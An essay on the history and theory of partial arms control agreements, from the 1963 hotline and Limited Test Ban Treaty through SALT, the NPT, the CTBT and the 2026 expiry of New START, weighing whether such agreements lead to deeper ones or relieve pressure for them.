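# Partial arms control agreements: stepping stones or safety valves?

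## The 1963 hotline and test ban and the treaties that followed

A partial arms control agreement limits one part of a dangerous activity and leaves the rest unrestricted. The usual example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but kept the right to test underground. A deeper agreement limits the activity itself, as a ban on all tests or a cap on weapons would. Some see a partial agreement as a stepping stone that makes a deeper one more likely or brings it sooner, while others see it as a safety valve that releases the pressure that would have produced a deeper one. The dispute has returned with the first agreements between governments on artificial intelligence, which are also narrow.

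Disarmament means getting rid of all or most weapons, whereas arms control assumes that rival states will stay armed and tries to make their rivalry less dangerous or less expensive. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. They allowed that this might mean fewer weapons or more of certain kinds. The test ban began as a disarmament proposal and became an arms control measure. The Soviet Union first proposed it in May 1955 as part of a general disarmament plan that also called for closing all foreign military bases, a demand Washington was never going to accept. The two governments began negotiating about testing by itself only later.

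Whether an agreement counts as partial depends on which activity one wants to limit. A ban on all nuclear test explosions would end testing but only partly limit nuclear weapons, since a state can keep and build weapons without testing them. Much of the disagreement over the 1963 agreements arises because people wanted to stop different activities.

### The hotline

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. During the crisis, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Afterward both men wanted to ease tensions and calm public fear of nuclear weapons, and within a year their governments agreed to a direct communications link and a test ban.

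The link, soon known as the hotline, came first. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up "for use in time of emergency" in a memorandum of understanding signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963. A telegraph circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The line carried only text, so there was no red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Each government agreed to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The line opened on 30 August 1963, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits.

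The memorandum did not limit any military activity. Neither side gave up a weapon, a test or a deployment, and neither promised to send a message before it acted. Strictly, the hotline therefore falls outside the definition of a partial agreement, and arms controllers usually class it as a risk-reduction measure. It still belongs beside the test ban because the two governments produced both in one summer, in response to the same alarm.

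### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

By then, people across much of the world had come to object to nuclear testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. A moratorium held for nearly three years but collapsed in September 1961. In 1962 four nuclear powers, now including France, carried out a record 178 tests, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites. In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them.

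The negotiators had spent years failing to agree on inspections for a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered all nuclear test explosions, including underground ones. In Moscow in July 1963 they settled for a partial ban and agreed on a text in ten days. Article I obliges each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, whether or not it is a weapon test, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. Parties also may not cause or encourage anyone else to carry them out. Underground explosions remain lawful if their radioactive debris stays within the borders of the state that sets them off. The treaty does not limit the number or size of underground tests, or the weapons themselves. It also contains no provision for inspections. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect explosions in the three forbidden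 environments well enough.

In the preamble the three governments declared that they sought to end all nuclear weapon tests "for all time" and were determined to keep negotiating towards that goal. This can be called a weak follow-on duty, a clause that obliges the parties to a partial agreement to keep negotiating towards a deeper one. It is weak because it sits outside the operative articles and sets no date or forum.

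The 1963 test ban treaty has unlimited duration, but Article IV lets any party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Later negotiators copied the formula almost word for word. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 includes it but requires six months' notice and an explanation, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) sets out. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave a treaty on missile defence.

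The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given their support in exchange for four commitments on continued weapons work, known as the safeguards. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

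The test ban treaty largely did what its text required. The three original parties stopped testing in the open, and Kimball and Boese counted 124 states that had joined. France and China did not join and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. American and Soviet testing continued underground for about three decades. According to the US State Department, as reported in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but set an important precedent for arms control. Supporters of either view could accept that assessment, but they disagree about how valuable the precedent was and what was given up for it.

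### The treaties that followed

Four later agreements matter most to the argument. The dates below are when each was signed or, for treaties open to all states, when it opened for signature.

| Date | Agreement | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum | Nothing; it created a direct text link between Washington and Moscow | All weapons and tests |
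| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Underground tests |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to states without them | The arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers, subject to a duty to negotiate |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I | Missile defences, and the number of missile launchers | Warheads per missile; bombers |
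| 3 July 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests |
| 24 September 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions (not yet in force) | The weapons themselves |

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in exchange the nuclear powers commit under Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament. This duty to negotiate further is in the body of the treaty, though it too lacks a deadline. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

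SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a pair of US-Soviet agreements. The first, the ABM Treaty, limited anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. It held each side to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that if one side could shield itself from retaliation, the other would build more missiles to get through the shield, and in a crisis might fear that its own forces had become useless. The second agreement was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

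SALT I did not restrict MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which the United States had begun to deploy in 1970 and which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. A state could therefore keep to its frozen number of launchers and still multiply its warheads. SALT I went further than the test ban because it capped weapons, but it too was partial. Washington and Moscow did not agree to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads until they signed START II in 1993, and that treaty never took effect.

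The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came eleven years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and still allowed underground explosions ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Even so, it was stuck in the Senate in the 1980s amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recalls, and it entered into force only in 1990. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty came 33 years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

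### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still in force, but the limits on US and Russian arsenals have expired. New START, the 2010 treaty between the two countries, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. *After New START* (2026) calls this the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries have had no legally binding limits on their strategic forces. That slightly oversimplifies the history, since the SALT I freeze lapsed in 1977 and for some years afterwards the two sides kept to expired or unratified ceilings by declaration alone.

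Russia made a similar offer this time. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries informally observe New START's central limits for a year. Donald Trump at first called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. After the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States objected that New START was partial. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that it left out tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and of which Russia has more. He also wanted any new treaty to deal with China's growing arsenal. Washington therefore let the partial agreement expire while it sought a wider one. It had not secured one by November, though nine months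 is not long in arms control.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has been waiting thirty years to take effect. Under Article XIV, it does so 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, according to CTBTO (2025), the body preparing to monitor the ban. Nine of the 44 have not ratified or no longer do. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Other states keep joining, and Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In practice, most governments already behave as if the treaty applied. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer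 than twelve took place in the past three decades.

That restraint now looks less secure. In the autumn of 2025 Trump directed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. What he meant is unclear, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and that some listeners took the order to concern missiles and other delivery systems. On 15 November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Russia would take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or another power tested, and that it would be too optimistic to rule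 out a resumption of testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Neither the 1963 treaty nor the threshold treaty of 1974 would prohibit an underground test below 150 kilotons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept its members but no longer produces agreement among them. Its parties review it about every five years, and the conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without a common document. The chair did not name the states that had blocked it, but the United States and Iran had clashed over Iran's nuclear programme since the opening day, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how, over four drafts, the negotiators dropped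 calls for a successor to New START, a halt to the production of material for bombs, and no first use of nuclear weapons, and added more about dialogue, crisis communications and contacts between armed forces. They retreated from limits on weapons to measures like the hotline, and could not agree even on those. The next conference is due in 2031.

The most recent statement at the highest level came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. They announced no negotiations on cutting arsenals, which China has consistently refused to join because, it says, its own arsenal is much smaller. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports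 that Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it.

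## The case that partial agreements lead to deeper ones

### Kennedy's first step

On 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators in Moscow finished, Kennedy explained the test ban on television. His *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) is the best-known statement of the stepping-stone view. Kennedy said the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of nuclear weapons or restrict their use in war. He still called it "an important first step" and closed with the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

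Kennedy claimed four benefits for the treaty. It would cut radioactive fallout, and it would limit the arms race in a way that left the United States more secure than unrestricted testing would. It could also ease tension and lead to broader agreements, and it could help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. He was cautious about the last two, which depended on what governments did next. He said nobody could be certain what further agreements would follow, but they might deal with preparations for surprise attack, the numbers and types of weapons, or the spread of nuclear arms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came five years later and the SALT I freeze on launchers nine years later, so two of his three guesses came true at least in part. His only explanation of how one agreement might produce another was that both sides could "gain confidence and experience in peaceful collaboration".

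Kennedy was also promoting the treaty. As Kimball and Boese point out, he thought he needed strong public support to get it through the Senate. In August the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency printed the speech as a pamphlet, *Step toward peace, report to people on nuclear test ban treaty* (1963). The speech is good evidence of what Kennedy hoped for, but it doesn't show whether a first step makes a second more likely. Several scholars have tried to explain how it could.

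### Reciprocated gestures

The American psychologist Charles Osgood argued that making more proposals did little good because each superpower took the other's for tricks. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he recommended a method he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a conciliatory step in advance and takes it without waiting for a bargain. The step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large and plain enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the first government takes a bigger one. If the adversary does nothing, the first government can reverse its step with little harm. Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) describes the hoped-for result as a race to reduce tension in place of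 the arms race.

If Osgood was right, responses should follow gestures quickly, and the steps should grow. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that 1963 came close to a trial of the idea and described it in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). The main steps were these:

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces that the United States will not test in the atmosphere as long as other states do not |
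| 11 June | The Soviet Union drops its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen; Washington then drops its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation |
| 15 June | Khrushchev announces a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| 20 June | The two governments agree on the hotline |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
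| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint expedition to the moon |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union |
| 17 October | The UN General Assembly, with both governments in favour, calls on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit |

The exchange slowed in the autumn. Etzioni attributed this not to a Soviet refusal but to the Kennedy administration's growing worries about the public expecting too much, the approaching election year, and increasingly bitter objections from allies, above all West Germany. On his account, the method stalled because it was working too fast for Washington's politics. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November, so nobody knows whether he would have resumed it.

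Bunn thinks Etzioni stopped counting too early. Under Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, the two governments made parallel cuts in the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), and Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets and in troops facing each other in Central Europe. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example", according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russia. Nobody negotiated these steps in detail or verified them, but officials consulted informally before each announcement, so the steps look more like quiet bargains than the unilateral gestures Osgood had in mind.

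Many of the steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had carried out more than a hundred tests in its 1962 series (Hamblin 2013, *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*), so it could pause without giving up much. Osgood wanted the early steps to be easy, but a government might take an easy step anyway, for its own reasons.

Another difficulty with using GRIT to support the stepping-stone view is that it mainly explains how the test ban came about, with the treaty as the reward for earlier gestures. To show that the treaty led to further progress, one has to look at the steps taken after August 1963. The wheat sale, the resolution on weapons in orbit and the cuts in fissile material are evidence of continued cooperation, but none of them capped either side's arsenal.

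### Shared expertise

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) offers a different explanation, centred on government advisers. He argues that a group of American specialists, including physicists, economists and strategists, worked out the idea of nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government to negotiate on that basis, and passed the idea on to the Soviet Union. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to see adopted. Adler traces their case against missile defences from American seminars and advisory committees to the ABM Treaty of 1972.

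Negotiations matter here because they bring together experts from both sides and give them an official task. If the explanation is correct, Soviet officials should at first reject the American reasoning and start to use it after contact with the specialists. Some of the evidence fits. American analysts at the RAND Corporation found in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. In 1973 James Dougherty noted some change after the Cuban crisis and signs over the following decade that Moscow was taking Western ideas more seriously. In January 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference, a regular international meeting of scientists. A joint Soviet-American study group on disarmament began in 1965 and met for ten years.

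Thomas Schelling, a member of the group, also thought minds had changed. In 1969 he told a congressional subcommittee that the prospects for talks on strategic weapons were now "serious and businesslike", unlike the "fantasy and pretense" about complete disarmament at the start of the decade. He attributed this change partly to technical progress and partly to ten years of writing, hearings, budget arguments and negotiation with allies and enemies.

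The partial treaty's contribution is less clear. The specialists had worked out most of their theory between 1958 and 1960, before the treaty, and some of the unofficial meetings with Soviet counterparts also predate it. At the Geneva conference of 1958, experts from both blocs spent two months studying how to detect secret tests, in preparation for a comprehensive ban. The failed attempt at that deeper agreement may therefore have taught the two sides as much as the partial one did. Adler also lists ordinary Soviet motives for signing in 1972, including fear of American technology, a wish to establish parity with the United States by treaty, and the hope of saving money. Ideas may have influenced the terms Moscow accepted more than its decision to sign.

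### Verification and standing bodies

Kennedy told viewers that the treaty prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves can police". Some in the American military still worried about cheating. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence, remembered hearing that the Soviets might test behind the moon. Kennedy granted that a test millions of miles out in space might escape notice for the time being, but said the United States could build a system to detect it. On 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty entered into force, the United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites, designed to detect such tests.

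The stepping-stone argument is that governments learn from an easy agreement that their instruments work, that the other side mostly complies, and that they can sort out doubtful events without a crisis. This makes them readier to sign something harder. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, gives some support to part of this argument. He compared three early attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow, of which one failed at once, one held for a while and then collapsed, and one succeeded. Cooperation was more likely to start and to last when neither side expected to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders took a long view, and when cheating was hard to hide. In his account, the two governments learned by experiment in these years, but they also learned from failures, which weakens the claim that the learning comes from signed agreements.

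If skill in verification carries over, later treaties should use the methods of earlier ones. SALT I did so in a general way, by extending the 1963 test ban's principle of checking compliance from outside a country's territory. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. But neither treaty produced the satellites, since the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit for intelligence since 1960.

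Banning only what can be seen from a distance can also keep agreements partial. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, and SALT I did not restrict multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). Negotiators who follow this principle may get better at partial agreements without getting closer to comprehensive ones. To go further, they need inspections, which Moscow refused in 1963.

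A standing body could help in more practical ways, by keeping staff and files together and giving diplomats somewhere to meet when relations are bad. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whose work Adler summarises, argued that even an incomplete patchwork of security agreements can build habits, including the expectation that talks will continue through a crisis. SALT I is a better example than the Limited Test Ban Treaty, because it established the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met regularly to discuss compliance. The test ban treaty set up no permanent body, and it came after both the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, which had been meeting since 1962, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961.

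### The Senate and the treaty texts

Before 1963 nobody knew whether a nuclear agreement with Moscow could win two-thirds of the Senate. Eisenhower and Kennedy had both met opposition from weapons scientists and military leaders. The Senate's approval of the test ban showed that such an agreement could pass. Later presidents could open negotiations at less political risk, and senators knew that supporting a treaty did not have to end their careers.

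The next votes fit this well. The Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 to 15 in 1969 and the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972. But in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the deeper agreement on testing itself, by 51 to 48. A president may learn little about the chances of a treaty that bans underground tests from a vote for one that allows them, especially since the safeguards had helped to win the first vote.

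Treaties can also oblige their parties to pursue further agreements. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recalled the aim of ending all nuclear tests, which the parties to the 1963 test ban had declared. Such a duty does not force anyone to sign anything, but it gives other governments, and officials inside the governments concerned, a promise to quote. The strongest case is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the duty to negotiate on disarmament. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, treats Article VI as a commitment to keep reducing arsenals until the five recognised nuclear powers reach zero, and describes how Barack Obama gave it new force in a 2009 speech in Prague. That reading goes further than the article's text, which requires negotiation in good faith.

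Article II of the 1963 treaty also lets a third of the parties require a conference to consider amendments. A group of states without nuclear weapons used it to seek a comprehensive ban, and the conference met in New York in January 1991. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States was opposed, so the conference ended without one. The clause let these states raise the promise of 1963 again 28 years later, but it did not let them force the original parties to keep it.

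### From sequence to cause

Many accounts describe the later treaties as descendants of the first. Hamblin writes that SALT, the later START reductions and the comprehensive ban "all trace their lineage" to 1963, and Russia Matters says the improved atmosphere of that period opened the way to the non-proliferation and strategic arms talks. The historian Hal Brands makes a fuller case in "Progress Unseen" (2006). Historians usually date détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, to Richard Nixon's presidency. Brands traces its origins to American arms control policy between 1963 and 1968, when Johnson's government kept working on agreements with Moscow while the Vietnam War took most of the public's attention.

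Sokov disagrees in *Arms Control During Detente* (2019). He counts Kennedy's speech of June 1963 among several initiatives that could have led to détente but had no lasting impact. He thinks détente began in 1969 because the balance of power had changed, both between East and West and within the West. If he is right, the treaties of 1968 and 1972 might have come without the test ban.

Whether partial agreements lead to deeper ones depends on how events after a partial agreement compare with what would have happened without it in otherwise similar circumstances. Nobody can observe the second case directly, so the fact that SALT followed the test ban does not show that the test ban led to SALT. The Cuban missile crisis may have frightened both governments into the test ban and into the agreements that followed, in which case the test ban did not cause the later agreements.

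Some evidence could still help show whether later cooperation came from the 1963 test ban or from fear after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials deciding whether to open the later talks might have written privately at the time that the test ban had shown Moscow would keep its word. Memoirs and anniversary speeches are much weaker evidence, because by then everyone knew the outcome. Later negotiators might also have saved time by reusing clauses, methods or channels from 1963. If fear was the cause, cooperation should have improved about equally on every nuclear question and then faded as the memory did. If the test ban was the cause, progress should have been fastest on closely related questions such as underground testing, where it was in fact very slow. Finally, one can compare pairs of rivals, or other dangerous activities, with and without a partial agreement, but only roughly, because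 governments that sign partial agreements probably get on better to begin with.

The evidence so far most easily shows that later treaties reused parts of earlier ones, such as the withdrawal clause and the reliance on each side's own instruments to verify compliance. But copying a clause saves only a few days of drafting, which does little to explain the decision to limit missiles.

### Limited measures for their own sake

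Schelling and Halperin's defense of limited measures did not depend on those measures leading to deeper agreements. They judged arms control by its effect on the danger and cost of war. A direct line between two capitals can prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis even if the two governments never agree on anything else. They also did not treat disarmament as the standard for judging lesser measures, because some reductions could make war more likely. For example, a reduction could leave each side with a few vulnerable missiles that it would be tempted to fire first.

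*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) calls this aim stability and names two others, disarmament and advantage over the rival. It argues that policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once. Kennedy's speech supports this. He spoke of an ultimate hope for general and complete disarmament, but he also assured Americans that under the treaty, testing by other nations could never offset the strength of U.S. strategic forces. An agreement can therefore satisfy people who want very different things from the next one. This helps it pass but makes it a poor guide to whether another will follow.

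Their argument means that a critic who calls partial measures a mistake must show that governments would have gone further, or done so sooner, without them. Even if the test ban had led to no further agreements, it would still have stopped the three original parties from spreading fallout, and the hotline would still have been there for the next crisis.

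## The case that partial agreements relieve pressure and delay deeper ones

### I. F. Stone's essay

The American journalist I. F. Stone came close to arguing that the test ban relieved pressure and delayed deeper agreements. In September 1963 he greeted the treaty in his newsletter with the words "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again" (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). By 1970 he thought it the outstanding example of delusion in disarmament talks. His essay in *The New York Review of Books* on 7 May that year is the fullest early statement of the safety-valve view.

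Stone's explanation starts with strontium-90, a radioactive substance that open-air tests scattered and that the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium. It fell on pasture and reached children through cows' milk. Opponents of the arms race had warned for years about nuclear war, which most people could not really imagine. Now they could also warn parents about their children's milk. Stone called this hypochondria in the service of idealism, and he thought it had won the campaign majority support in the United States, Japan and elsewhere. But it also tied the campaign to one symptom of the arms race. Once open-air testing stopped, support "evaporated rapidly", and the campaigners were left with only their warnings about nuclear war.

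Stone also thought that talks on limiting strategic weapons could and should have begun in 1963, when relations with Moscow were at their best for years, instead of in 1969. He blamed the delay on the way Kennedy's government had promoted the treaty at home, as a victory in the arms race. McNamara told senators in August 1963 that confining Soviet tests to underground sites would prolong American technological superiority, and that the United States would go from more than 500 missiles to over 1,700 by 1966. Khrushchev had dropped his demand for a complete ban and got almost nothing in return. Stone believed this helped to bring him down in 1964 and made his successors more cautious. On this account, a lopsided partial agreement can discredit the leader on the other side who was willing to sign it.

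Some of what Stone wrote weakens his own argument. He thought the treaty had for a time made agreement on larger matters possible, which is the stepping-stone view, and he complained that Kennedy wasted the chance. He also doubted that public opinion could have produced the treaty without the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's economic troubles. If public pressure could not win even a partial ban alone, losing that pressure may not have made a deeper agreement much less likely. The target of 1,700 missiles dated from 1961, so the treaty did not cause the build-up, though it failed to stop it. In January 1964 Johnson did propose a verified freeze on missiles and bombers, and Moscow turned it down.

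One of Stone's numbers is also wrong. He wrote that the United States had tested more than twice as often in the seven years since the treaty as in the eighteen before it. He relied on a figure of 98 earlier tests, which a press officer at the Atomic Energy Commission gave him by telephone, but the United States carried out about that many in 1962 alone.

### Other critics

By the mid-1970s several people who had worked on arms control were making similar complaints. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called his 1975 article "The Charade of Piecemeal Arms Limitation". Boyer quotes him as saying that the test ban may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Hamblin (2013) argues in *Environmental Legacy of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that the rush of tests in 1962 casts some doubt even on the ecological benefit.

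Jerome Spingarn, a former adviser to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in 1974 that observers had begun calling superpower diplomacy "cosmetics". He meant treaties that dealt grandly with trivial or non-existent threats and helped statesmen politically at home. His example was Nixon's flight to Moscow to sign SALT I a few months before the 1972 election. Spingarn's point differs from Feld's, because a cosmetic treaty might do no harm. A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the same point by quoting John Stuart Mill's remark that a small remedy for a great evil "produces no result at all". The safety-valve view requires the stronger claim that the small remedy makes the large one harder to get.

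Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for twelve years, gave the most extended critique in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She held both superpowers responsible for the arms race but, according to a review in Kirkus Reviews (1976), also accused the United States of starting the build-up and sabotaging several opportunities for disarmament. She wrote that SALT had "institutionalized" the competition. A treaty that specifies the weapons each side may keep gives both governments a respectable reason to build up to the limits.

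Myrdal had worried about the order of agreements before. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* recounts that in 1967 she was arguing that a non-proliferation treaty alone would strengthen the few states that already had nuclear weapons. Sweden proposed combining that treaty with a comprehensive test ban and a halt to the production of fissile material for bombs. The package made sense as a bargaining position, because states without nuclear weapons could offer only their promise never to build any, and once they had given it they had little left to trade for limits on the superpowers. A partial agreement may therefore relieve pressure from other governments as well as from the public.

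Not everyone who knew the negotiations agreed with Feld. In the same year, Doty's *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975) credited the test ban and the ABM Treaty with introducing the two powers to "the practice of verified restraint". The disagreement continued after the Cold War. In "The Folly of Arms Control" (2000), Jonathan Schell, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, compared arms control to the appeasement of the 1930s. The Arms Control Association's *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000) replied that he had largely ignored its achievements.

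### Four mechanisms

The critics conflate four ways a partial agreement could delay a deeper one, though each would leave different evidence in the historical record.

Stone's argument about milk is that people who campaign against a harm they can see or measure in their own homes stop when it goes away, even if they know that the larger danger remains. If this is right, concern should fall soon after the harm ends, especially among those who worried about fallout in particular, and persist where the harm persists. That fits Australia and New Zealand, which took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its open-air tests in the Pacific. A treaty like SALT I, which ended no harm that anyone could feel, should not have reduced concern in this way.

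People may also relax because they believe governments have the problem under control. If so, the ceremony around an agreement matters more than its terms, and even the hotline, which limited no weapons, could have calmed the public. Concern should then fall when agreements are publicized and return when a crisis or a new missile shakes people's confidence. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the test ban, the easing of the Cuban conflict and vague signs of better relations had encouraged the public to turn its attention elsewhere. His remark is stronger evidence than Stone's recollection because he wrote it within months of the test ban, before the Vietnam War came to dominate American politics. But he did not separate the effects of the three causes.

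Some activists drew the same conclusion as the public. In 1963 Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the American student left, cited the test ban as a sign that the Kennedy administration understood the need for some agreements with Moscow to prevent nuclear war. According to Boyer, its members distrusted the administration on nearly everything else, but they assumed it would manage the nuclear danger, and they put their effort into other causes.

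A government can also win over a treaty's opponents by promising new programmes. This bargaining happens among officials and legislators, and the public may not notice it. Opponents should state their conditions before the vote, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did with the safeguards for the 1963 test ban treaty, and spending should rise afterwards. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told senators that the military budget would probably go up as a result of the treaty. But these programmes delay a deeper agreement only if the laboratories and test sites that grow because of the first treaty then work against the second. If the programmes would have gone ahead anyway, the opponents gained nothing extra and the treaty changed little.

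Finally, competition can move into activities the treaty still allows. Stone wrote that American scientists learned to do almost everything underground that they had once thought possible only in the atmosphere, including work on warheads for MIRVs and ABMs. Two decades after the treaty, DeWitt (1983), in *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban*, counted almost one nuclear explosion a week worldwide, most of them underground. If this mechanism is at work, activity in the permitted area should rise as activity in the forbidden area stops, and giving up the permitted area should become harder with time, because weapons designers come to depend on it. The laboratories would have lost less from a ban on underground tests in 1963, when they had less experience with them, than ten years later. The size of the effect depends on how well the permitted activity substitutes for the forbidden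 one, and McNamara was counting on underground testing being a poor substitute for the Soviet Union.

The last two mechanisms do not depend on a peace movement. Even if historians showed that the public stayed alarmed throughout the 1960s, a defender of the safety-valve view could still point to the laboratories. And a collapse in public concern would prove little about delay if officials had always largely ignored the public.

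### Coser and Meyer

The safety-valve view takes its name from sociology. Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, argued that conflict within a group often benefits the group, because people who can press their claims openly force it to adjust. Groups that suppress conflict accumulate grievances, and many protect themselves with what Coser called safety-valve institutions, which give people a substitute target for their hostility or a harmless way to release it. A person who uses them "need no longer aim at reaching a solution" and seeks only relief from the tension. Because the relationship that caused the trouble stays the same, Coser thought these institutions served both the individual and society incompletely. He also suggested that rigid societies need them most.

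The test ban only partly fits this. Coser distinguished realistic conflict, in which people want a specific result, from nonrealistic conflict, in which they want to release tension and almost any opponent will do. The campaign to stop open-air testing was realistic by that standard, because it made a definite demand of the governments responsible, and they met it. The treaty was a safety valve in Coser's sense only if people were really afraid of nuclear war and fallout stood in for it. Stone thought something like the reverse, that the activists feared nuclear war and the wider public feared for its children's health.

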